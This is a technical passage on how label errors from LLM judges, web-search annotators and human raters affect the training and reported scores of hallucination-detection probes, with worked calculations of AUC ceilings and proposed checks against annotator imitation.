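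Sharma and colleagues kept labels that appeared in at least four of five runs. Removing messages without a clear result discarded 6% of the data with the most consistent settings and 25% with the least consistent. Classifiers trained on the remaining labels scored higher than classifiers trained on human labels, but each was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are right. Experts who compared the two sets of labels showed no clear preference.

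Obeso and colleagues apply a similar-looking filter to TriviaQA, but theirs selects questions by how reliably the target model answers them. It keeps the questions that the target model answered right all five times or wrong all five times, according to an LLM judge.

This filter should remove nearly all random grading errors, but it can miss errors caused by a wrong reference answer. If the judge misgrades 5% of answers at random, the chance that it grades five wrong answers as right is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. But if the dataset's reference answer is wrong, the judge can make the same mistake five times, and the question passes the filter with the wrong label.

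The filter is very hard on borderline questions. If each answer is right with probability $p$, a question stays with probability $p^5 + (1-p)^5$:

| Chance that the target model answers correctly | Chance that the question stays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 0% | 100% |

Suppose the target model always gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 400, the borderline questions. If it answers each question once, half of its 400 wrong answers will be on borderline questions. After filtering, about 25 borderline questions are left, and they account for 6% of the wrong answers.

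Obeso and colleagues apply the filter to both the training set and the test set, then balance right and wrong answers. Their linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has an AUC of 0.95 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on long responses. The filter may account for some of that difference, but the tasks also differ in many other ways, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Filtering is easier to justify for training data than for test data. A probe may learn well enough from clear cases, but it will also be used on questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, so the test set should include them. It is better to label each answer to these questions carefully than to discard the questions.

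### Having people relabel disagreements

People can decide the doubtful labels if there aren't too many. For xFinder, the small answer extractor, Yu and colleagues had people relabel every training item on which GPT-4's two passes disagreed, and all 4,934 mathematics items, even where the passes agreed.

The annotators took about 20 seconds per item and earned 2 yuan for each, on top of their salaries. At those rates, one human pass over the mathematics items takes 27 hours and costs about 9,900 yuan, not counting the work of resolving any disagreements. A pass over the whole training set would have taken about 150 hours.

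How much this removes depends on how similar the two passes are. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of items, and two wrong labels always match:

| Correlation between the passes' errors | Items that people review | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% |

When two annotation passes tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, so people reviewing the disagreements have less to check but miss more mistakes. A low rate of disagreement can mean that the labels are good or that the two passes share their errors. Relabelling all the mathematics was a sensible precaution because it didn't rely on disagreement to find mistakes.

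### Using a second model to choose items for review

Another way to choose items is to have a second model estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, and send the most doubtful ones to people. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, tested this on six classification tasks. GPT-4o assigned the labels and, in the main experiment, also acted as the critic. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the corrected labels. These are its test accuracies:

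| Task | Share people reviewed | GPT-4o's labels only | After review | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 12% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Photographs of clothing | 22% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| Car models | 10% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 87.9% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

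Human review of between a tenth and a third of the items recovered about 55% of the lost accuracy for car models, 62% for clothing, and 79% to 90% in the other four tasks. The share of items reviewed in each task matched GPT-4o's error rate on that task, so a perfect critic would have sent people all the incorrect labels and no others. A researcher needs a gold set to know that rate in advance.

In separate tests, the best critic was usually a different model from the annotator, although GPT-4o often criticised its own labels nearly as well. Asking the critic to reason before giving its estimate helped in most cases. Lin and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small gold set, then using the most accurate as the annotator and the second most accurate as the critic.

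They also changed how the classifier learns from partly reviewed data. If $\ell_i^{(m)}$ is the training loss on item $i$ with the model's label and $\ell_i$ is the loss with the human label, the total is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{(m)} + (\ell_i - \ell_i^{(m)})\,\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\right).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing it for review. If an item had a 20% chance of review, its correction counts five times, to make up for similar items that nobody checked. On average, this gives the same loss as if people had labeled every item.

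Very small review probabilities make the method unstable because they give a few corrections enormous weights. On the car photographs, one way of setting the probabilities reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11.5%. Lin and colleagues instead recommend reviewing every item above a fixed level of doubt, the method in the table. This avoids the large weights, but items below that level are never reviewed, so the guarantee about the average loss, which requires every item to have some chance of review, no longer holds. Label errors in items that the critic scores below that level will stay in the data unless people also check a random sample of those items.

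All six tasks involve choosing from a fixed set of answers. For factual labels, the critic would probably need its own web search.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang introduced in 2019, looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. It needs no second annotator:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and use it to predict the labels of the fifth, then repeat for each part. No item's own label then influences its prediction.
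2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it across the items that carry it. This average is the threshold for that label.
3. Look for items whose predicted probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold. These are the likely label errors.

Suppose the items labelled "error" have an average predicted probability of error of 0.70. An item labelled "correct" is then suspect if its predicted probability of error is 0.85, but not if it is 0.60. A separate threshold for each label accounts for a classifier that is less confident about rare labels.

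A researcher who is training a probe already has a suitable classifier, so the extra work is five short training runs. All items from one response should stay in the same part, because their hidden states and label errors may be related.

The method works best when label errors are scattered at random within each class. If an annotator mistakenly marks one obscure true date as false but labels most similar dates correctly, the classifier will probably disagree with that label. If the annotator marks most obscure true dates as false, the classifier learns to do the same, so the wrong labels look normal. It may then flag the few obscure dates with correct labels, and deleting them would make the data worse.

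Sending suspect items to human reviewers is better than deleting them automatically, especially in the test set. If a probe is used to choose which test items to remove, most of them will be items where its prediction differed from the label, so its score will rise even if those labels were correct.

### Retraining an annotator on its own labels

Before strong general models became cheap, some researchers trained a small annotator and used it to produce its own further training data. In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that compared each sentence of a response with a reference document. They trained the first version on an existing dataset with human-checked labels. They then used it to label responses from 13 more models to the same questions, and trained the second version on the larger dataset. They used the second version to label responses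 on new topics, which produced the data for the third.

| Version | Sentences in the dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12,188 | 84.9% |
| Second | 209,241 | 88.2% |
| Third | 822,520 | 89.6% |

GPT-4 scored 87.0% on the same test. The annotator gained nearly 5 points without more human labels, but the second round of growth added only 1.4 points from about 613,000 extra sentences.

Gu and colleagues generated several labels for each sentence and used the most common one, which gave better results than a single label. Their annotator also had a reference document, which gave it evidence beyond its own memory. An annotator without documents or search would have only its own knowledge in every round, so it would have less chance to correct its errors.

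The original human labels were also biased, because GPT-4 had written the first draft of each annotation and people tended to leave its drafts unchanged. The test set came from the same dataset, so if GPT-4 regularly made a mistake that people overlooked, an annotator would score higher on the test by repeating it.

Retraining can also make a regular mistake more frequent. Suppose an annotator mislabels a certain kind of item 70% of the time. It labels each item five times, the majority wins, and the next version learns to reproduce the resulting mix of labels:

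| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items it usually gets wrong | 70% wrong | 84% wrong | 97% wrong |
| Items it usually gets right | 30% wrong | 16% wrong | 3% wrong |

Overall accuracy rises if the second kind of item is more common, so the damage wouldn't show in a single accuracy figure. Results from real models won't match these numbers exactly, since training on varied examples can correct some mistakes. A researcher who retrains an annotator should measure its errors after each round on several kinds of item, including obscure facts and true details missing from the reference.

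## What label errors do to a probe and to its reported score

A probe learns from the training labels, and researchers score it against the test labels. A wrong training label can make the probe worse, while a wrong test label changes only the reported score, which may go down or up.

### Errors in the training labels

Randomly scattered errors do surprisingly little harm. Suppose an annotator flags a share $r$ of false items and a share $f$ of true ones, and its mistakes fall at random within each group. If an item with hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ has a probability $p(\mathbf{h})$ of being false, the probability that it carries the label "error" is

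$$f + (r - f)\,p(\mathbf{h}).$$

With enough data, a probe learns to predict this quantity, though a linear probe may do so only approximately. If $r > f$, the quantity rises with $p(\mathbf{h})$, so the probe still ranks items in the right order, but its probabilities are no longer accurate. The planted-error audit found roughly $r = 1$ and $f = 0.158$ for spans annotated by the web-search pipeline. At those values, the probe's probabilities are too high, and an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.41.

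Random errors also make each label less informative. Let $a$ be the share of "error" labels that are wrong and $b$ the share of "correct" labels that are wrong. The gap between the average hidden states of the two labelled groups is then $1 - a - b$ times the gap between real errors and real correct items. If that factor is 0.7, finding the direction between the groups with the same precision takes about twice as many labels ($1/0.7^2 \approx 2$). A large dataset can make up for this. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to build probes, found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples.

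Sample-dependent noise is more dangerous because it can change the ranking. Suppose the annotator catches every false item but also flags 40% of obscure true items and 5% of well-known ones:

| Item | Real chance that it is false | Chance of the label "error" |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 20% | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52% |
| Well known | 40% | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 43% |

If the hidden states show which items are obscure, the probe will score the obscure item higher, although it is half as likely to be false. More labels from the same annotator won't fix this, because the probe will only learn the wrong order more precisely.

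### Noise experiments on TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of label errors in both training and test data. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. People labelled the answers for faithfulness to those documents, with up to six labels per sentence, and found hallucinations in 35% of the answers. The detectors were language models that read the document and the answer, not probes.

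The researchers made four noisy copies of the human labels. One came from an LLM judge and was 74.9% accurate. In the other three, 15% of the labels were wrong. "Dissenting worker" used the labels of individual annotators where they differed from the final ones, "dissenting label" swapped in minority votes at random, and the last copy had random flips. These are the F1 scores of two detectors:

| Labels | Few-shot detector, tested on these labels | Fine-tuned detector, tested on these labels | Fine-tuned detector, trained on these labels but tested on human ones |
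|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.929 | 0.708 | 0.643 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.638 |
| Dissenting label | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.631 |

Noisy training labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's score by 0.02 to 0.03. Noisy test labels changed the few-shot detector's score by as much as 0.24, even though the detector itself stayed the same.

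The few-shot detector scored so well against the judge's labels because the two were nearly the same system. The detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three worked examples in its prompt, and the judge appears to have been the same model without them. The detector's accuracy was 93.0% on the judge's labels and 73.8% on the human ones. That difference comes entirely from the 25.1% of answers the judge mislabelled, and it implies that the detector repeated about 88% of the judge's mistakes.

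The fine-tuned detector had a higher F1 on the judge's labels than on the human labels, but its accuracy was lower (68.5% compared with 72.7%), so the higher F1 has another cause. The judge's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 48% of the answers as errors, and F1 tends to rise when more answers are labeled as errors. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.52 on the human labels and 0.65 on the judge's.

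The few-shot detector's accuracy fell to 65.6% when labels were flipped at random, but only to 71.6% when the same number of wrong labels came from dissenting workers. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mostly about hard answers, which the detector often gets wrong anyway. If the label on such an answer is also wrong, the detector's mistake can be scored as correct.

According to the paper's introduction, sample-dependent noise hinders detection significantly, in contrast to random noise. The training results don't support this, and where the paper discusses them, it reports no significant difference between the two. The judge's labels did the least damage even though they contained the most errors, but the table has no error margins and differences of 0.01 may be due to chance.

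Sample-dependent noise may still harm probes. The fine-tuned detector started as a capable language model that could already compare an answer with a document, whereas a linear probe learns what counts as an error only from its labels. The paper also cites earlier work on text classification in which the language model BERT performed well with random noise but poorly with sample-dependent noise from automatic labelling.

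### How wrong test labels change the AUC

The measured AUC is the chance that a random item labelled "error" scores higher than a random item labelled "correct". Let $A$ be the probe's true AUC, which it would have with perfect labels, and let $a$ and $b$ again be the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. Suppose also that a mislabelled item scores no differently, on average, from other items that really are of its kind. There are four possible pairs:

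| Item labelled "error" | Item labelled "correct" | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really an error | Really correct | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| Really an error | Really an error | $(1-a)\,b$ | $1/2$ |
| Really correct | Really correct | $a\,(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| Really correct | Really an error | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

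$$\text{measured AUC} = (1 - a - b)\,A + \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Label errors of this kind pull every score towards 0.5. When the annotator and people flag the same share of items, $1 - a - b$ equals Cohen's kappa, so a kappa of 0.8 cuts the probe's margin above 0.5 by a fifth. A probe with a true AUC of 0.90 would then score 0.82.

#### The ceiling for the web-search labels

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that label errors limit performance. The estimate of that limit below is a new calculation from their audit that they do not report.

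Their AUC counts only annotated spans, so it excludes entities that the pipeline missed. The pipeline correctly flagged every planted error that it annotated, so $b$ is zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 entities, 200 of them false, 126 of the 287 flags were wrong. That makes $a$ 0.44, so a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of only 0.78.

On long responses by Llama-3.3-70B, the reported AUC is 0.87 for the linear probe and 0.90 for a LoRA probe, which also trains small sets of extra weights inside the model. The table shows the true AUC that each would need at different error rates:

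| False entities | Wrong "error" labels ($a$) | Measured AUC of a perfect probe | True AUC behind 0.87 | True AUC behind 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 0.78 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 40% | 23% | 0.89 | 0.97 | Impossible |
| 50% | 16% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

(If the pipeline skips true entities as often as false ones, the ceilings rise slightly, to 0.81, 0.90 and 0.93.)

Both reported scores are above the ceiling at 20%, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The test responses may contain more false entities. A perfect probe would measure 0.87 if about 35% of the entities were false, and 0.90 if about 45% were. Rates that high are possible, because the prompts demand as many specific details as possible. But when Srey and colleagues had an LLM judge check claims by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected 42% in one set of biographies and only 12% to 27% in eight other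 sets.

Alternatively, the pipeline may wrongly flag a smaller share of true entities in ordinary responses than the 15.8% it flagged in the audit. The audit's texts had about nine planted errors each, and a planted error can make a true detail beside it look wrong. A perfect probe could score 0.87 if 20% of entities were false and the pipeline wrongly flagged no more than about 7% of the true ones. But the pipeline could also flag more true entities in ordinary responses than in the audit, since details in those responses are probably harder to verify than facts from Wikipedia.

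The more worrying explanation is that the probe shares the annotator's mistakes, so it scores true entities mislabelled as errors higher than other true entities. Suppose 20% of entities are false and the probe ranks them above correctly labelled true entities 90% of the time. To score 0.87 against the annotator's labels, it would also have to rank the mislabelled true entities above the other true entities about 82% of the time. If the annotator's mistakes were independent of the probe's scores, that figure would be 50%.

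The probe and the annotator could wrongly flag the same true facts without the probe imitating the annotator. If a fact is obscure, the target model may have low confidence in it and the web may have little about it, so both would tend to flag it. But the same annotator labelled the training data, so the probe may also have learned what the annotator tends to flag. In the extreme case, a probe that copied the annotator exactly would have a measured AUC of 1.00. Its true AUC would be 0.92 on the annotated entities, and 0.82 if the test also included the entities the annotator missed.

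Label errors also affect the finding that the linear probe catches 65% of hallucinated entities when it flags 10% of supported ones. If 40% of entities are false and the label errors are independent of the probe's scores, about 23% of the entities labeled "hallucinated" are really true, and the probe correctly doesn't flag most of them. In that case, the probe would catch about 80% of the entities that are really false. If the probe makes the same mistakes as the annotator, the real figure would be lower, so researchers can't correct the reported score without knowing how the label errors are related to the probe's scores.

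### A training loss that tolerates some errors

The loss that Obeso and colleagues use reduces the harm from missed items and overlong spans:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s \in S} \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ is the set of annotated spans, $y$ is a label and $p_i$ is the probe's output for a token. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\ln p$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is 0. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an annotated span and 1 for all others. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1.

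Suppose the annotator misses an invented date, and the probe rightly gives one of its tokens a score of 0.9. Because the token is labeled 0, the penalty is 2.3. If the annotator had listed the date but wrongly labeled it supported, the penalty would be ten times as large. As $\omega$ approaches 1, the first sum disappears, and missed items stop affecting the probe.

The second sum deals with wide spans. In "born in 2002", suppose only the last token is wrong and the probe scores the four tokens 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. Judging every token against the label 1 gives a total penalty of 8.4 before weighting, nearly all of it from the low scores on the three correct tokens. The penalty is 0.1 if only the highest score is judged.

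Neither part helps when the annotator's verdict is wrong. A true date labeled "error" gets the tenfold weight, and the second sum pushes the probe to give at least one of its tokens a high score. All the wrong labels the audit found on annotated spans were of this kind. The test also can't detect one possible side effect, false alarms on ordinary words outside the spans, because only annotated spans count toward the AUC.

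Other researchers change the labels themselves. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained probes with labels of 0.975 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0. This discourages extreme confidence but doesn't correct a consistent bias in the labels. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) ignored the labels of spans containing a token to which the language model assigned a very low probability. That may remove some noise, but it could also remove useful examples, because invented names and dates are often improbable.

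### Which label source trains the best probe

Srey and colleagues trained probes on the same Qwen-3-8B answers, using labels from either ROUGE, AlignScore (a model that scores whether one text supports another) or an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUC.

The researchers kept the test labels fixed, but these came from the same LLM judge. A probe trained on the judge's labels could therefore gain by repeating the judge's mistakes. How much it could gain depends on how many mistakes there were. A person checked 100 answers from each dataset and agreed with the automatic labels this often:

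| Label source | TriviaQA | SciQ (science questions) | PopQA (obscure entities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| LLM judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

The judge's kappa with the person was 0.96 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on SciQ. By the AUC formula, a probe with a true AUC of 0.85 that didn't share the judge's mistakes would lose about 0.01 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on SciQ, so the test is nearly fair on TriviaQA and somewhat biased on SciQ. But the conclusion is probably right, because the judge's labels on SciQ were much more accurate than the ROUGE-L labels, which agreed with the person barely more than half the time. PopQA would show the bias most clearly, because all three label sources were about equally accurate there. A large lead for the judge's labels on PopQA would suggest that the probe had learned the judge's mistakes.

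A judge that works well on short answers can fail on claims from long responses. In a sample of 104 such claims about books, Gemini labelled every one as true, and an AUC can't be calculated when every label is the same. For these claims, the researchers switched to GPT-5.4 Mini, which agreed better with people.

### Has the probe learned correctness or the annotator's habits?

We can't answer this question from a high score on the annotator's own labels, or from a better score by a more powerful probe. On the Claude-made labels that Obeso and colleagues released, Liang and Wang report an AUC of 0.95 for a small neural network and 0.90 for a linear probe. The network may score higher because it detects more errors or because it copies the annotator more closely. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.87 above, because Liang and Wang score tokens instead of whole entities. Their accuracy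 column also repeats the AUC column digit for digit, so at least one is probably wrong.

#### Human labels

The most direct check is to score the probe twice on the same items, first with the annotator's labels and then with careful human labels. If the annotator's mistakes are independent of the probe's scores, the formula predicts that the human labels will raise the AUC. If the AUC stays the same or falls, the probe shares the annotator's mistakes. The TRIVIA+ few-shot detector is a clear case, since its F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.692.

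The human-labelled test set doesn't have to be large. With 100 false and 200 true entities and an AUC of 0.87, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. Entities from the same response aren't independent, so the real margin would be somewhat wider. A smaller set can reveal that a probe heavily imitates the label errors, but it can't reveal an AUC difference of 0.02.

CH-Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that probes can work without model-made labels. They used human labels for both training and testing, and the best probe had an F1 above 0.90 on two of their three tasks. It also beat an expert human annotator at deciding whether a response contained a hallucination. Hidden states therefore contain information about unsupported text that doesn't depend on how a language model labels it.

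Human labels also reflect the annotators' own tendencies. The annotators agreed only moderately before the researchers combined their labels (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 to 0.55), and a probe trained on the combined labels can predict the majority label better than one expert does. The same study also found that probes trained on deliberately edited text did poorly on the model's natural hallucinations. Accurate labels on unrepresentative text may therefore be less useful than noisier labels on representative text.

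#### A baseline that sees only the text

If the annotator tends to flag long, specific or obscure items, a classifier that reads only the text can learn to do the same. Training such a classifier on the probe's labels shows how much of the probe's score comes from cues like these. This baseline classifier should use at least each span's length, position and type, such as a date or a citation.

When the probe's score for an entity is the highest score of any of its tokens, a longer span has more chances to contain a high score. If token scores were random, a span of $m$ tokens would score higher than a span of $n$ tokens with probability $m/(m+n)$, so flagged spans of 8 tokens would score higher than supported spans of 4 tokens 67% of the time. Relational errors tend to produce long spans.

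Imitation of the annotator's habits can't easily explain all of the probe's score. For Llama-3.3-70B, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, scored the same way on the same spans, had an AUC of 0.71. Entropy needs no training, so it can't have learned those habits. The rise from 0.71 to the linear probe's 0.87 may come from better information about errors, from imitation, or from both.

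A probe has to be compared with a strong baseline. Salehmohamed and colleagues compared their probes with measures of similarity between the response and the reference answer. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.86 on 5,000 test examples, while the similarity measures scored 0.41 to 0.42. An AUC below 0.5 means that a measure ranks items backwards, and reversing these rankings would give 0.58 to 0.59. But the similarity measures weren't trained on the labels, whereas the probes were trained on labels from the same judge that produced the test labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well a trained text classifier could have done.

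Such a classifier can do extremely well when the errors have a recognisable style. In HaluEval, an older benchmark, a language model wrote the wrong answers on request. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two benchmarks of natural errors. A probe with a similar score on HaluEval might be detecting only deliberately wrong writing.

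A more informative design is to train a classifier on features of the text, then add the hidden states and measure how much the AUC rises. A rise shows that the hidden states add predictive information beyond those particular features, although a stronger text classifier might achieve part of the same gain without the hidden states.

A text baseline that matches the probe doesn't prove that the probe learned the annotator's habits, either, because a capable model can recognise false statements in text it didn't write. Srey and colleagues had a separate language model read the text, and probes on that model's internal signals remained competitive with probes on the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when applied to another model's text. They take this as a sign that the probes detect general features of factuality,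 but the same annotator had labelled every model's text, so a probe that had learned the annotator's habits would transfer just as well.

#### Transfer to labels from another source

A probe that has learned only one annotator's habits should do badly on a task where the labels come from somewhere else. Mathematics is a good test because each final answer is either right or wrong, and doubts about obscure names are irrelevant. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on 500 problems from the MATH dataset without training them on any mathematics. An LLM judge compared each final answer with the known solution.

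| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.88 | 0.88 |

(Semantic entropy here samples ten solutions and measures how much their final answers vary.)

A probe that detected only obscure dates couldn't achieve these scores, so they are good evidence that the probes also detect something more general. That may be the difficulty of the problem rather than errors in the solution. Hard problems tend to have longer solutions and more wrong answers, and the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, which tends to give longer solutions higher scores. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem would remove the effect of difficulty, and a baseline that uses only solution length would show how much length contributes. The training data also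 included TriviaQA answers with reference-based labels, so the results can't be attributed to the web-search labels alone.

A separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B avoids the last problem. Linear probes trained only on long responses with web-search labels came within 0.05 AUC of trivia-trained probes on TriviaQA, where the labels came from reference answers. Trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 AUC behind the long-response probes on long responses, however much trivia they were trained on. The researchers conclude that long responses need their own training data. That may well be right, but the same gap would appear if the long-response probes gained part of their score by imitating the web-search annotator, whose labels were not used to train the trivia probes.

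Failure to transfer is much weaker evidence of bad labels. In tests by Srey and colleagues, a probe on the last token's hidden state in Qwen-3-8B averaged 0.79 on new datasets of the same kind but only 0.60 when the kind of task changed, for instance from short answers to multiple choice. The judge's labels on the short answers were at least 94% accurate, and labels for the other tasks came from direct comparison with the reference answer. Label noise therefore can't explain most of the drop, and a probe trained on good labels can still fail on an unfamiliar task.

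#### Items where the annotator is wrong

Items that the annotator mislabelled are the best test of whether a probe copies the annotator or detects errors, because the two would give these items opposite scores. Salehmohamed and colleagues studied a related group, the responses on which their LLM judge disagreed with a simpler labelling rule. Hidden states varied more for these responses than for the rest, which suggests they were unusual or ambiguous. But that result doesn't show which label the probe's scores followed, or which label was right.

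This check needs a blind sample of human labels, and a second person should review the disagreements, since some will be human mistakes. The researcher then compares the probe's scores for pairs of true entities, each with one that the annotator wrongly flagged and one that it didn't. If the wrongly flagged entity scores higher in about half of the pairs, the probe doesn't share this kind of mistake. If it scores higher in 80% of them, that would mean the probe shares many of the mistakes. The same comparison works for false entities that the annotator accepted.

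The sample has to be fairly large. The human check of the web-search labels produced only eight disagreements. At the same rate, a sample of 400 spans would contain about 64 disagreements, of which perhaps 50 would be true entities labeled "error".

A high figure could mean that the probe learned the annotator's errors, or that it would have given the same obscure facts high scores anyway. To help separate these explanations, the researcher can train a second probe on the same model's hidden states, using labels from another source, such as trivia answers checked against references, and run the same comparison. If the second probe also gives the wrongly flagged entities high scores, the target model was probably unsure about them. If only the original probe does, it probably learned to do so from its labels.
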